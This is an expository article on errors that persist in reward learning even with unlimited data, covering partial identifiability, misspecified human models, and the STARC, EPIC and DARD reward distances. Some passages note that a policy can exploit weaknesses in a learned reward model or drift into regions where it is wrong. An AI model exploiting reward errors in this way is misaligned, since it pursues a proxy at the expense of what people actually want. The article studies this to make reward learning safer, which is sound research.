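# Errors that remain in reward learning with unlimited data, and how to predict their consequences

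## What does it mean for a learned reward to be wrong even with unlimited data?

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each step or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers then train an AI system to earn as much reward as it can. This approach is useful when nobody can write the goal down. For example, hardly anyone could give a formula for clarity, even though most people can say which of two explanations is clearer.

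Some errors in a learned reward come from having too little data, but others remain even with unlimited data, because the data don't determine the goal or because the method makes a false assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse (2025) asked whether theorists can characterise these remaining errors and describe their consequences.

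### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts in a sequence of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The transition function describes how the state changes after each action, which here is how fast the room warms or cools. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

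Suppose that a step with the heater on adds three degrees, that a step with it off takes three away, and that the room starts at 65°F. The policy just given brings the room to 68°F and then alternates between 71°F and 68°F, so it earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every step after that. To add up an endless series of rewards, theorists weight each one by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The total is the return:

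return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the policy's return is 9, and no policy can do better from that start. A policy that heats only below 66°F lets the temperature swing between 65°F and 68°F and gets about 4.7. One that never heats gets 0. Ranking all possible policies by expected return gives the policy order. A policy's regret is the difference between the best policy's return and its own, which is about 4.3 for the 66-degree policy.

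In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the designer supplies the reward and the agent finds a good policy by trial and error. With reward learning, the system must first learn the reward from data.

### Behaviour and comparisons as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, usually a person's observed behaviour, and works back to a reward function that would explain it. It cannot do this without a human model, an assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, single out three such models as standard. The simplest takes the person to act optimally. A more forgiving one takes the person to be Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions more often:

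probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the person favours actions with higher Q*. In the 65°F room, Q* is 9 for turning the heater on and 7.29 for leaving it off. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person would turn it on about 85% of the time. Under the remaining model, maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random. Skalse and Abate defend this model with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections, because any mistake on the faster route would have bad consequences.

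Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of language models rely on, uses comparisons instead. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Then they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use RL to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is the action. Lambert notes that the standard version has no transitions or discounting, since an episode ends after a single answer.

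The usual human model here is the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write it as

probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In their running example, two language models answer a question about who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change, and the human judge prefers the second answer. If the second answer's reward were 2 points higher than the first's, the formula would give it an 88% chance of being preferred. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the last stage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy may otherwise exploit weaknesses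 in the reward model.

Lambert regards IRL and RLHF as the same problem at a high level, although researchers often treat them as separate fields. Their similarity matters more than their differences for studying errors that remain with unlimited data. Both methods infer a hidden reward function from data that depends on it, and both must assume what form that dependence takes.

### Error that more data removes, and error that it does not

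If people prefer the better of two answers 88% of the time, the share observed in 25 comparisons will typically miss that figure by six or seven percentage points, and the share observed in 2,500 will miss it by well under one. This sampling error can be serious in practice. According to Lambert, the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 drew on only 33,000 prompts.

In a second case, one answer is correct and short, the other is wrong and long, and evaluators pick the long one 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward gap approaches log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. More data makes this error more certain. With 25 comparisons, there is roughly a 15% chance that most of them favour the correct answer, and with 25 million there is practically none.

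Skalse and Abate describe such cases with an abstract model that leaves out sampling altogether:

1. There is a true reward function R*, which captures what the person wants.
2. A process g turns reward functions into data, so the learner receives g(R*). In IRL this is the person's policy. In RLHF it is the probability with which people prefer either item of each pair.
3. The learner has a built-in human model f. For any reward function R, f(R) is the data that a person with reward R would produce if the human model were true.
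4. The learner converges to some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*).

The equation means that the learned reward, passed through the assumed human model f, reproduces the real data exactly. Unlimited samples would reveal the distribution they come from, so g(R*) can stand for that entire distribution, and the number of samples doesn't appear in the equation. The algorithm doesn't appear either. Every IRL method that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour has the same f, so one theorem covers them all. Because it is this general, the equation can't show how fast a real method approaches the limit, or which solution it will pick if there are several.

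If f and g are the same function, R* is a solution, and the only problem is that other reward functions may be solutions too. If f and g differ, R* may not be a solution.

### Where lasting error comes from

Ambiguity, which statisticians call partial identifiability, arises when several reward functions fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is common even with infinite data. For example, if a person works a heater by hand and never errs, a reward for a comfortable room explains the behaviour, but so does a reward for having the switch on below 70°F and off above it, regardless of the effect on the room. Both rewards have the same optimal policy in winter. In summer, when the same switch runs an air conditioner, an agent that optimised the switch reward would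 make a cold room colder. Skalse and Abate find the same pattern for the standard models of human behaviour. The ambiguity does no harm while the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned in, but they cannot guarantee this in a new one. For people who discount the future non-exponentially, as psychologists think most do, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that inverse reinforcement learning in general cannot even identify the correct optimal policy.

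Misspecification is a mismatch between f and g. Suppose the person's thermometer reads three degrees too high. The person wants 70°F, trusts the display, and keeps the room between 65°F and 68°F. A learner that assumes the person knows the real temperature will conclude that the target is about 67°F. This conclusion fits the data perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data, and another year of observation wouldn't correct it. Better psychology can reduce the mismatch, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove it, since a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. RLHF is also vulnerable to misspecification, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model of how people judge, and the evaluators who favoured the long answer don't judge that way.

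Sometimes no reward function fits the data exactly. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three reward differences (A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A) must add up to zero, but matching these probabilities would require them to add up to about 2.5. Skalse and Abate exclude such cases by requiring that every output of g also be a possible output of f. They do this because a learner's behaviour on data that no reward function fits depends on details that the abstract model omits. Real methods return the reward function that fits best, and even with unlimited data, which function that is can depend on how often each comparison appears in the data.

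Poor coverage is harder to place in the model, which assumes that the learner sees all of g(R*), such as the person's policy in every state or people's preferences over every pair. Real data cover only some situations. If nobody ever recorded the room above 80°F, any reward for that range fits equally well, and the gap is a form of ambiguity. If such records are rare, unlimited data would eventually fill the gap. With a realistic amount of data, however, the average error can look small while the error in the rare region is large, and an agent seeking high reward may go to that region. Optimisation changes which situations occur, so coverage has to be judged against the policy that training produces, which isn't available when the data are collected.

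### Why the limit is worth studying

The fifth of the seven questions in Skalse's agenda is whether methods such as RLHF and IRL would arrive at a good reward function if they ran forever. If not, Skalse asks, "can we say anything about the errors that might persist in the limit?" This matters in practice for IRL in particular. Skalse's first reason for working on IRL is that behaviour is far more plentiful than the labelled comparisons RLHF needs, and when data are plentiful, most of the remaining errors are ones that more data cannot fix.

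Skalse's case for studying reward learning rested on the limits of imitation. A chess program that learns only from human games may become slightly better than the players it learned from, by combining the best of many of them. To invent new strategies and outclass them entirely, it needs something like a reward to maximise. Skalse expected the same to hold in other fields once people want AI systems to do what nobody yet knows how to do. An obvious objection in early 2025 was that language models owed most of their ability to imitating text, with RL only refining the result, and Skalse granted that the reward step was "not essential" for the models of the time.

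The concession on this point is now more out of date than the argument. Lambert reports that DeepSeek's R1 model took 147,000 GPU hours of RL, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling RL could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours, and RL's share of the compute behind frontier models was still rising. Much of this growth is in RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, so there is no need to model human judgement. The growth therefore supports Skalse's view of reward optimisation more than it supports the importance of learned rewards. Reward optimisation and learned rewards both matter in tasks that no program can check.

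Skalse hopes the theory will either establish how some form of reward learning can solve outer alignment, with a proof that the method works, or explain precisely why none can. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying what an AI system should do. The theory concerns the reward function that people give to the training process. It does not address inner alignment, the question of which goals a trained system actually acquires. Even a perfect R_H would leave that question open, and Skalse allows that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

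Within those bounds, we have to answer several other questions before the one about lasting error. One is whether reward functions are the right way to represent goals. Skalse and Abate have elsewhere given examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express, and a person with such preferences has no R* for the equation to start from. Another is how similar two goals must be for a system to safely pursue one in place of the other. A third is what happens when a system pursues a goal that is not close enough.

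The distance between two reward functions written as tables of numbers is a poor measure of how close they are. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces an enormous distance but doesn't change how the reward function ranks policies, while reversing the sign of very small rewards reverses that ranking and produces only a tiny distance. Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance, which depends on how differently two reward functions rank policies.

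## How can the size of an error in a reward function be measured?

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between options A, B and C, whose true rewards are (2, 1, 0). A policy is then a set of probabilities for the three options. The reward function (200, 100, 0) ranks every policy correctly, but its Euclidean distance from the true rewards is about 221. The reward function (8, 10, 0) is only about 11 away, even though it wrongly gives B the highest reward.

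An alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how much true reward it earns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and warns against relying on it. The policy may earn little because the training went badly, even if the learned reward is accurate. It may also earn a lot despite an error that would matter under other conditions. If the learned rewards were (10, 0, 2), for instance, the agent would correctly choose A. But if A became unavailable after deployment, the agent would choose C, the worst option.

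### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

A useful distance should predict how much true reward people could lose by trusting the learned reward. Suppose training moves an agent from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which the learned reward rates at least as highly. Let J*(π) and J_H(π) be a policy's expected return under R* and R_H. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, the loss is

loss = (J*(π₁) − J*(π₂)) / (max J* − min J*)

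The worst-case regret W is the largest loss over all pairs of policies with J_H(π₂) ≥ J_H(π₁). It covers training that stops halfway as well as training that reaches the learned reward's favourite policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, look for a distance d with positive constants L and U such that, for every pair of reward functions,

L · d(R*, R_H) ≤ W ≤ U · d(R*, R_H)

They call d sound if the right-hand inequality holds. A small distance then guarantees that no policy the learned reward prefers can be much worse than the one it replaces. They call d complete if the left-hand inequality holds, so that a large distance always means there is some pair of policies on which trusting R_H is costly. L and U may depend on the environment but not on the reward functions. (If every policy earns the same true reward, there is nothing to lose, and the formal definitions multiply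 through by the range to avoid dividing by zero.)

### Differences that do not matter

A distance that is both sound and complete must be zero exactly when two reward functions have the same policy order. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy order in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other using only three kinds of change.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. S′-redistribution also preserves the ranking. It moves reward between the states an action might lead to without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose pressing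 a button opens the left or the right door with equal chance. A reward of 2 for the left door and 0 for the right is then equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

### The STARC distance in three steps

STARC is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. It is a family of distances, all built in the same way:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate's usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares.
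2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters. (If the result is zero everywhere, leave it alone.)
3. Measure the distance between the two results. In the usual version this is half the straight-line distance, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

With a single choice between three options, the first step is to subtract the mean. For example, suppose the true rewards are (2, 1, 0) and the learned rewards are (8, 10, 0). A learner can arrive at these learned rewards when no reward function fits people's comparisons.

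| | True | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B, C | (2, 1, 0) | (8, 10, 0) |
| After subtracting the mean | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 4, −6) |
| After dividing by the length | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.27, 0.53, −0.80) |

The straight-line distance between the last two lists is about 0.70, so the STARC distance is about 0.35. A reversed ranking would give a STARC distance of 1, and two reward functions at right angles to each other, such as (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), would give about 0.71.

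An agent that maximises the learned reward picks B and earns a true reward of 1, when A would have earned it 2. True rewards range from 0 to 2, so the agent loses half the range. In the worst case, it loses 60%. A policy that picks B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has a learned reward of 8, the same as A, but a true reward of only 0.8. Switching from A to this policy therefore loses 1.2, or 60% of the range, without lowering the learned reward.

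For three one-step options, plane geometry shows that the worst-case loss W is between d and about 2.3 times d. A distance d of 0.35 therefore implies a worst-case loss between 35% and 81%, and the actual value, 60%, is near the middle of that range.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions. For soundness, they start from the fact that if two standardised reward functions differ by at most ε at each step, the returns of any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy with a higher learned return can then lower the true return by at most twice that amount. For completeness, they represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. In the three-option example, these points fill a triangle. A reward function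 is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. If the true and learned rewards point in different directions, some two policies have the same learned return but different true returns, and the difference grows with the angle between the directions. Neither proof guarantees that the constants have a useful size in a large environment.

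### Why any two such distances agree

Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, with constants L₁, U₁ and L₂, U₂. The worst-case regret W is the same quantity for both, so it links them:

L₁ · d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ · d₂, and therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂

Swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives d₁ ≥ (L₂/U₁) · d₂. Each distance is therefore within constant factors of the other, and the constants are the same for all reward functions. If a learned reward approaches the true one under one of these measures, it does so under all of them.

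Skalse and colleagues infer that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is right about guarantees of this form, but the constants in these guarantees allow STARC distances to differ in practice. Two of them can rank the same pair of learned rewards differently by closeness to the true reward, and some predict regret much better than others.

### The earlier distances, EPIC and DARD

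Gleave and colleagues had proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the first distance that compares reward functions without training a policy. EPIC removes potential shaping by adjusting each transition's reward for the average reward of random transitions out of its start and end states. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions. Correlation subtracts means and ignores scale, so this formula also gives 0.35 for (2, 1, 0) and (8, 10, 0). The two distances differ when actions affect later states.

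Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to ignore how the environment works, because people may deploy an agent somewhere new. They prove an upper bound on the loss from using the learned reward's optimal policy. The bound holds even under unfamiliar dynamics if the sampled transitions cover those the policies make. They also explain why no distance can give a lower bound for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so no reward function can cause a loss. STARC can give a lower bound because it is defined for a fixed environment.

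Skalse and colleagues object that Gleave's upper bound grows with the size of the numbers in the reward function, when it should depend on how much reward an agent could gain or lose. Suppose two reward functions give the same large rewards to impossible transitions and tiny, opposite rewards to possible ones. The EPIC distance between them can be arbitrarily close to zero, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other. EPIC is therefore not sound by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

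EPIC's distances can also be misleading in practice because its averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the learned reward is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the environment instead. In a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, one learned reward produced policies as good as those trained on a shaped version of the true reward. EPIC placed it 0.69 from the true reward, and DARD placed it 0.03 away. In a robot-arm task called Reacher, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8 per episode, against 82.3 for a reward fitted by regression. EPIC wrongly rated the preference-based reward as closer to the true reward, while DARD ranked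 the two correctly.

DARD has no proven regret bound, and one of its terms can still depend on impossible transitions. In an example from Skalse and colleagues with three states in a fixed loop, DARD gives a positive distance between two reward functions that differ only on transitions that never occur. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as happens in robotics with short time steps.

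### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They generated pairs of random reward functions and moved from one member of each pair to the other in 16 steps, because unrelated random rewards are nearly always far apart. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they found the best policy for each reward function, calculated how much it lost under the other, and averaged the two losses to get the regret. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with regret.

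| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Subtraction alone | 0.304 |
| Normalise, then subtract | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, straight-line distance | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |

The STARC versions here use a first step that is easier to compute than the smallest sum of squares. It replaces the reward for each action with the advantage of taking that action once and then returning to a fixed reference policy, in this case one that acts at random. Normalising was essential, because when this first step was used without it, the correlation fell to 0.146, worse than plain subtraction.

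The gap between STARC and the other two distances, EPIC and DARD, depends partly on how each measures length. With the most favourable choice for each, DARD scored 0.861 and EPIC 0.830, while normalised versions of STARC ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. The highest score, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes potential shaping but not S′-redistribution. The experiment also tested milder conditions than the theorems cover. It considered only optimal policies and random reward functions, which are unlikely to include the extreme cases in which EPIC fails.

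Larger environments require estimates from samples, and these can be poor. In the Reacher environment, Skalse and colleagues used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. This order is correct, which is enough for choosing between candidates. But a regret bound depends on the distance itself, and an estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards would make the bound useless.

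*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) also disputes that STARC takes little computation. STARC's practical version needs the long-run value of the reference policy in each state. The paper argues that calculating this can take about as much work as finding a good policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid, although the calculation involves only one fixed policy per reward function. EPIC and DARD avoid this calculation but need data on most transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore designed another distance for sparse samples, but it lacks STARC's two-sided guarantee.

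No estimate can detect an error in a region that the samples miss. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one spot beyond the maze's wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. With samples from an agent moving at random, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017. Adding samples from an expert, which included more data from beyond the wall, raised the distance to 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards in the study.

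### One environment, but every policy

A STARC distance applies only to one environment and one discount factor. If the button from the earlier example starts to open the left door 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 1.8 under the reward function that gives 2 for the left door, and still worth 1 under the one that gives 1 for either door. An agent that could take a certain reward of 1.5 instead would now press the button under the first reward function but not under the second. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can calculate the distance for the environment where the agent will be used, but this requires knowing that environment in advance, or at least being able to sample from it.

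Within its environment, the distance is strict. The learned rewards (10, 0, 2) and (8, 10, 0) are equally far from (2, 1, 0), at 0.35, and both have a worst-case loss of 60%. Yet an agent that fully optimised (10, 0, 2) would choose A and lose nothing. The distance counts the mistake about B and C just as heavily because W includes pairs of policies that a well-trained agent would never use. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might permit more lenient distances.

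In 2025 Skalse listed both stricter and looser distances as open problems. A stricter distance would require two reward functions to rank policies similarly in every environment, but nobody had established exactly when two reward functions rank them identically in every environment. Skalse gives a counterexample showing that such functions can differ by more than potential shaping and positive scaling. Suppose two reward functions reward only one particular action in one particular state. One gives 1 if the action leads to state X and 0.1 if it leads to Y, and the other gives the reverse. Under any dynamics, the two differ only in the action's average reward, so they always rank policies the same way. EPIC still gives them a positive distance.

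Under a looser distance, two reward functions might be close whenever their optimal policies are similar. Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for when two reward functions share their optimal policies in a given environment, but Skalse considers it too messy to build on easily. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead defines distances directly for particular uses. Its distance for planning is zero whenever the optimal policies coincide, so (10, 0, 2) would count as a perfect substitute for (2, 1, 0). This distance is reasonable if A stays available and the agent optimises fully, but it is less suitable for RLHF, where developers deliberately keep the policy near its starting point, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

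## Which reward functions can unlimited data not tell apart, and when does that matter?

Suppose again that the true rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), and that the learner's model of the human is correct. With unlimited data, the learner could then settle on (10, 0, 2) only if it fits the data as well as the true rewards do. Someone who always makes the best choice picks A under either reward function, so no amount of data about their choices can tell the two apart. A Boltzmann-rational person with the true rewards picks B more often than C, which rules out (10, 0, 2).

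### Groups of rewards that produce the same data

Every data source f sorts reward functions into groups. R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if they would produce exactly the same data, meaning f(R₁) = f(R₂). In their paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, the learner finds the group that contains the true reward function, but which member it returns depends on the algorithm.

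Skalse and Abate measure the size of a group by its diameter, the largest STARC distance between any two of its members. They call the diameter of the largest group the upper diameter and that of the smallest group the lower diameter.

Suppose a task consists of a single choice among three options, A, B and C, and the person doing it never errs. If the person always picks A, the reward functions (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) both fit, since each makes A the only best option, but they disagree strongly about B and C. The group they belong to has a diameter of about 0.87. If the person instead sometimes picks A and sometimes B, but never C, then A and B must be tied for best. Every reward function that ties A and B above C ranks all policies in the same way, so that group has a diameter of 0. The upper diameter is therefore about 0.87 and the lower diameter is 0. Skalse and Abate do not calculate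 the upper diameter for larger environments, but they expect it to be large.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Two of the changes that preserve the policy order also leave no trace in behaviour. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. A Boltzmann-rational person's odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their Q* values, so the odds stay the same. S′-redistribution doesn't change Q* at all, because it preserves each action's average reward:

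E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a

The average is over the states S′ to which the action may lead.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only changes to the reward function that cannot be detected from Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and that the same is true of maximum causal entropy behaviour. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number is not one of them, because if β is known, doubling every reward makes the person's choices visibly more consistent.

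Optimal behaviour conceals much more. R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here ψ acts as a new value function. One can give each state any value, then choose rewards so that the old best actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short. Nothing in the person's behaviour shows by how much they fall short.

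The table shows that comparisons of trajectories (complete runs through the environment) reveal more about the reward function than most behaviour does. The table's noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a trajectory's return in place of an answer's reward.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that shows every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
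| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | The same changes as for whole trajectories, plus positive scaling |

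Comparisons between fragments leave so little ambiguity about the reward function because they are very flexible. A person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, and so reveal the absolute level of that step's reward.

The rows on behaviour assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every state, but real demonstrations show only what the person does in the states they visit. This hardly matters for a Boltzmann-rational person, who sometimes takes every action and so eventually reaches every reachable state. An optimal person, however, may never enter large parts of the environment. According to Skalse and colleagues, the learned reward in those parts can vary greatly but not arbitrarily, because it must still make entering them unattractive.

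### Why noisy behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour

With rewards of (2, 1, 0) and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The logarithms of the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 1, which equals the difference between the rewards in each pair. A person who never errs picks A every time, so their choices reveal only that A is best.

Mistakes are informative here because their frequency depends on how much reward the person loses by making them. If the person instead picked the best option 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random, B and C would be chosen equally often whatever their rewards, and the data would again show only that A is best.

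Error-free comparisons of single outcomes also fit many reward functions, because they show which outcome people prefer but not by how much. This matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose people always prefer A to B and B to C. Their rewards for A, B and C could be (2, 1.5, 0) or (10, 1.5, 0). If an agent can choose either B or a coin flip between A and C, the coin flip is worth 1 on average under the first reward function and 5 under the second, so the agent should take B in the first case and the coin flip in the second. Comparisons between lotteries like this coin flip also show how strong the preferences are relative to each other, so they leave open only the scale of the rewards and a few changes that never affect a choice.

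Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information from noise depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and that the learner must see each pair compared many times to learn the exact probabilities. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences.

### When ambiguity does no harm

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function in the group leads to the same result for the intended use. If h is what people want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy, the condition is that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies h(R₁) = h(R₂).

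Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour pass this test in the environment where the learner observed them. All members of a group have the same policy order, so both diameters are 0. It therefore doesn't matter which member the algorithm picked, whether an agent optimises the learned reward fully or stops halfway.

Optimal behaviour is sufficient data only if the agent will fully optimise the learned reward, and even then the person must show every optimal action. If people with two equally good options may always take the same one, the learner can't distinguish a tie from a strict preference. A reward of zero everywhere then fits whatever they do, because it makes every action optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour does not determine the set of optimal policies.

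Combining two sources of data can reduce the ambiguity, but only if each source rules out reward functions that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment. Adding comparisons to demonstrations may therefore speed up learning without resolving much of the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited demonstrations.

### The unknown constant in language-model rewards

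When people compare whole trajectories, the potential must be the same at every starting state, because the trajectories may start in different places. In RLHF, each prompt is a separate starting state, but people usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by their own constant. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to the scores of both answers leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

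This does not affect standard RLHF. The policy chooses answers but does not influence the prompts, so the constants add the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

People's comparisons of answers to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 5 and 3, and two answers to a legal question at 1 and −1. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring half of this pool as training data will keep both cooking answers. A reward model that scored the legal answers at 11 and 9 would fit people's comparisons equally well, but the developer would then keep both legal answers. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that, depending on the constant added to each prompt's scores, differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to almost all of the variation in scores, while accuracy on pairs of answers to the same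 prompt stays exactly the same. Testing the reward model on such pairs therefore won't reveal the problem.

Scores from real reward models mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then compared each answer's score with its rank among the answers to that prompt. The relation between score and rank varied across prompts. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in answer quality, since a language model can be better at some questions than others, but within-prompt comparisons can't show how much of it does.

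Numerical ratings would settle the constant because, as *Poolwise* points out, fitting scores to them penalises any shift away from a prompt's average rating. This helps only if raters use the scale in the same way for different prompts. Another solution is to have people compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested such comparisons on two datasets with six base models and three kinds of reward model, and found substantial improvements. The comparisons helped markedly when the two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, so some of the gain probably came from clearer contrasts between answers rather than from settling the constant.

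### A new environment or a new discount

The guarantees for Boltzmann-rational behaviour no longer hold when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that steps right lands with equal chance on the square to the right or on either of the squares diagonally above and below it. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere in the next column to the right and −1 for landing anywhere in the next column to the left. A second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal squares on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. The two produce identical behaviour because, under both, stepping right earns 1 on average, stepping left earns −1, and stepping up or down earns 0. If the grid stops being slippery, stepping right earns more than stepping left under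 the first reward function, and less under the second.

Even a slight change in the dynamics can have this effect. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and a reward function adds 1,000 for one state and subtracts 1,000 for the other. These changes cancel on average. If the chance of the first state rises to 51%, they add an average of 20, which may outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the old and new dynamics differ. For any choice of average rewards for the affected actions, some reward function produces those averages in the new environment and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

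Skalse and Abate show that if the dynamics differ for even one action in one state, the upper and lower diameters in the new environment are both 1, the maximum. Every group then contains reward functions that rank policies in opposite, or almost opposite, ways, whatever the true reward is. The theorem covers all three standard models of behaviour, and anything else computed from Q*, because S′-redistribution does not change Q*. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories, since the person sees which state each action led to. However, these comparisons do not determine the rewards for transitions that were unreachable before and become reachable in the new environment.

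Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, through potential shaping. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step and can take a payoff of 1 either now or one step later, but the learner concludes that the payoff is −98 now and −99 one step later.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff now, payoff later | 1, 1 | −98, −99 |
| Values at discount 0.99 | 1, 0.99 | −98, −98.01 |
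| Values at discount 0.9 | 1, 0.9 | −98, −89.1 |

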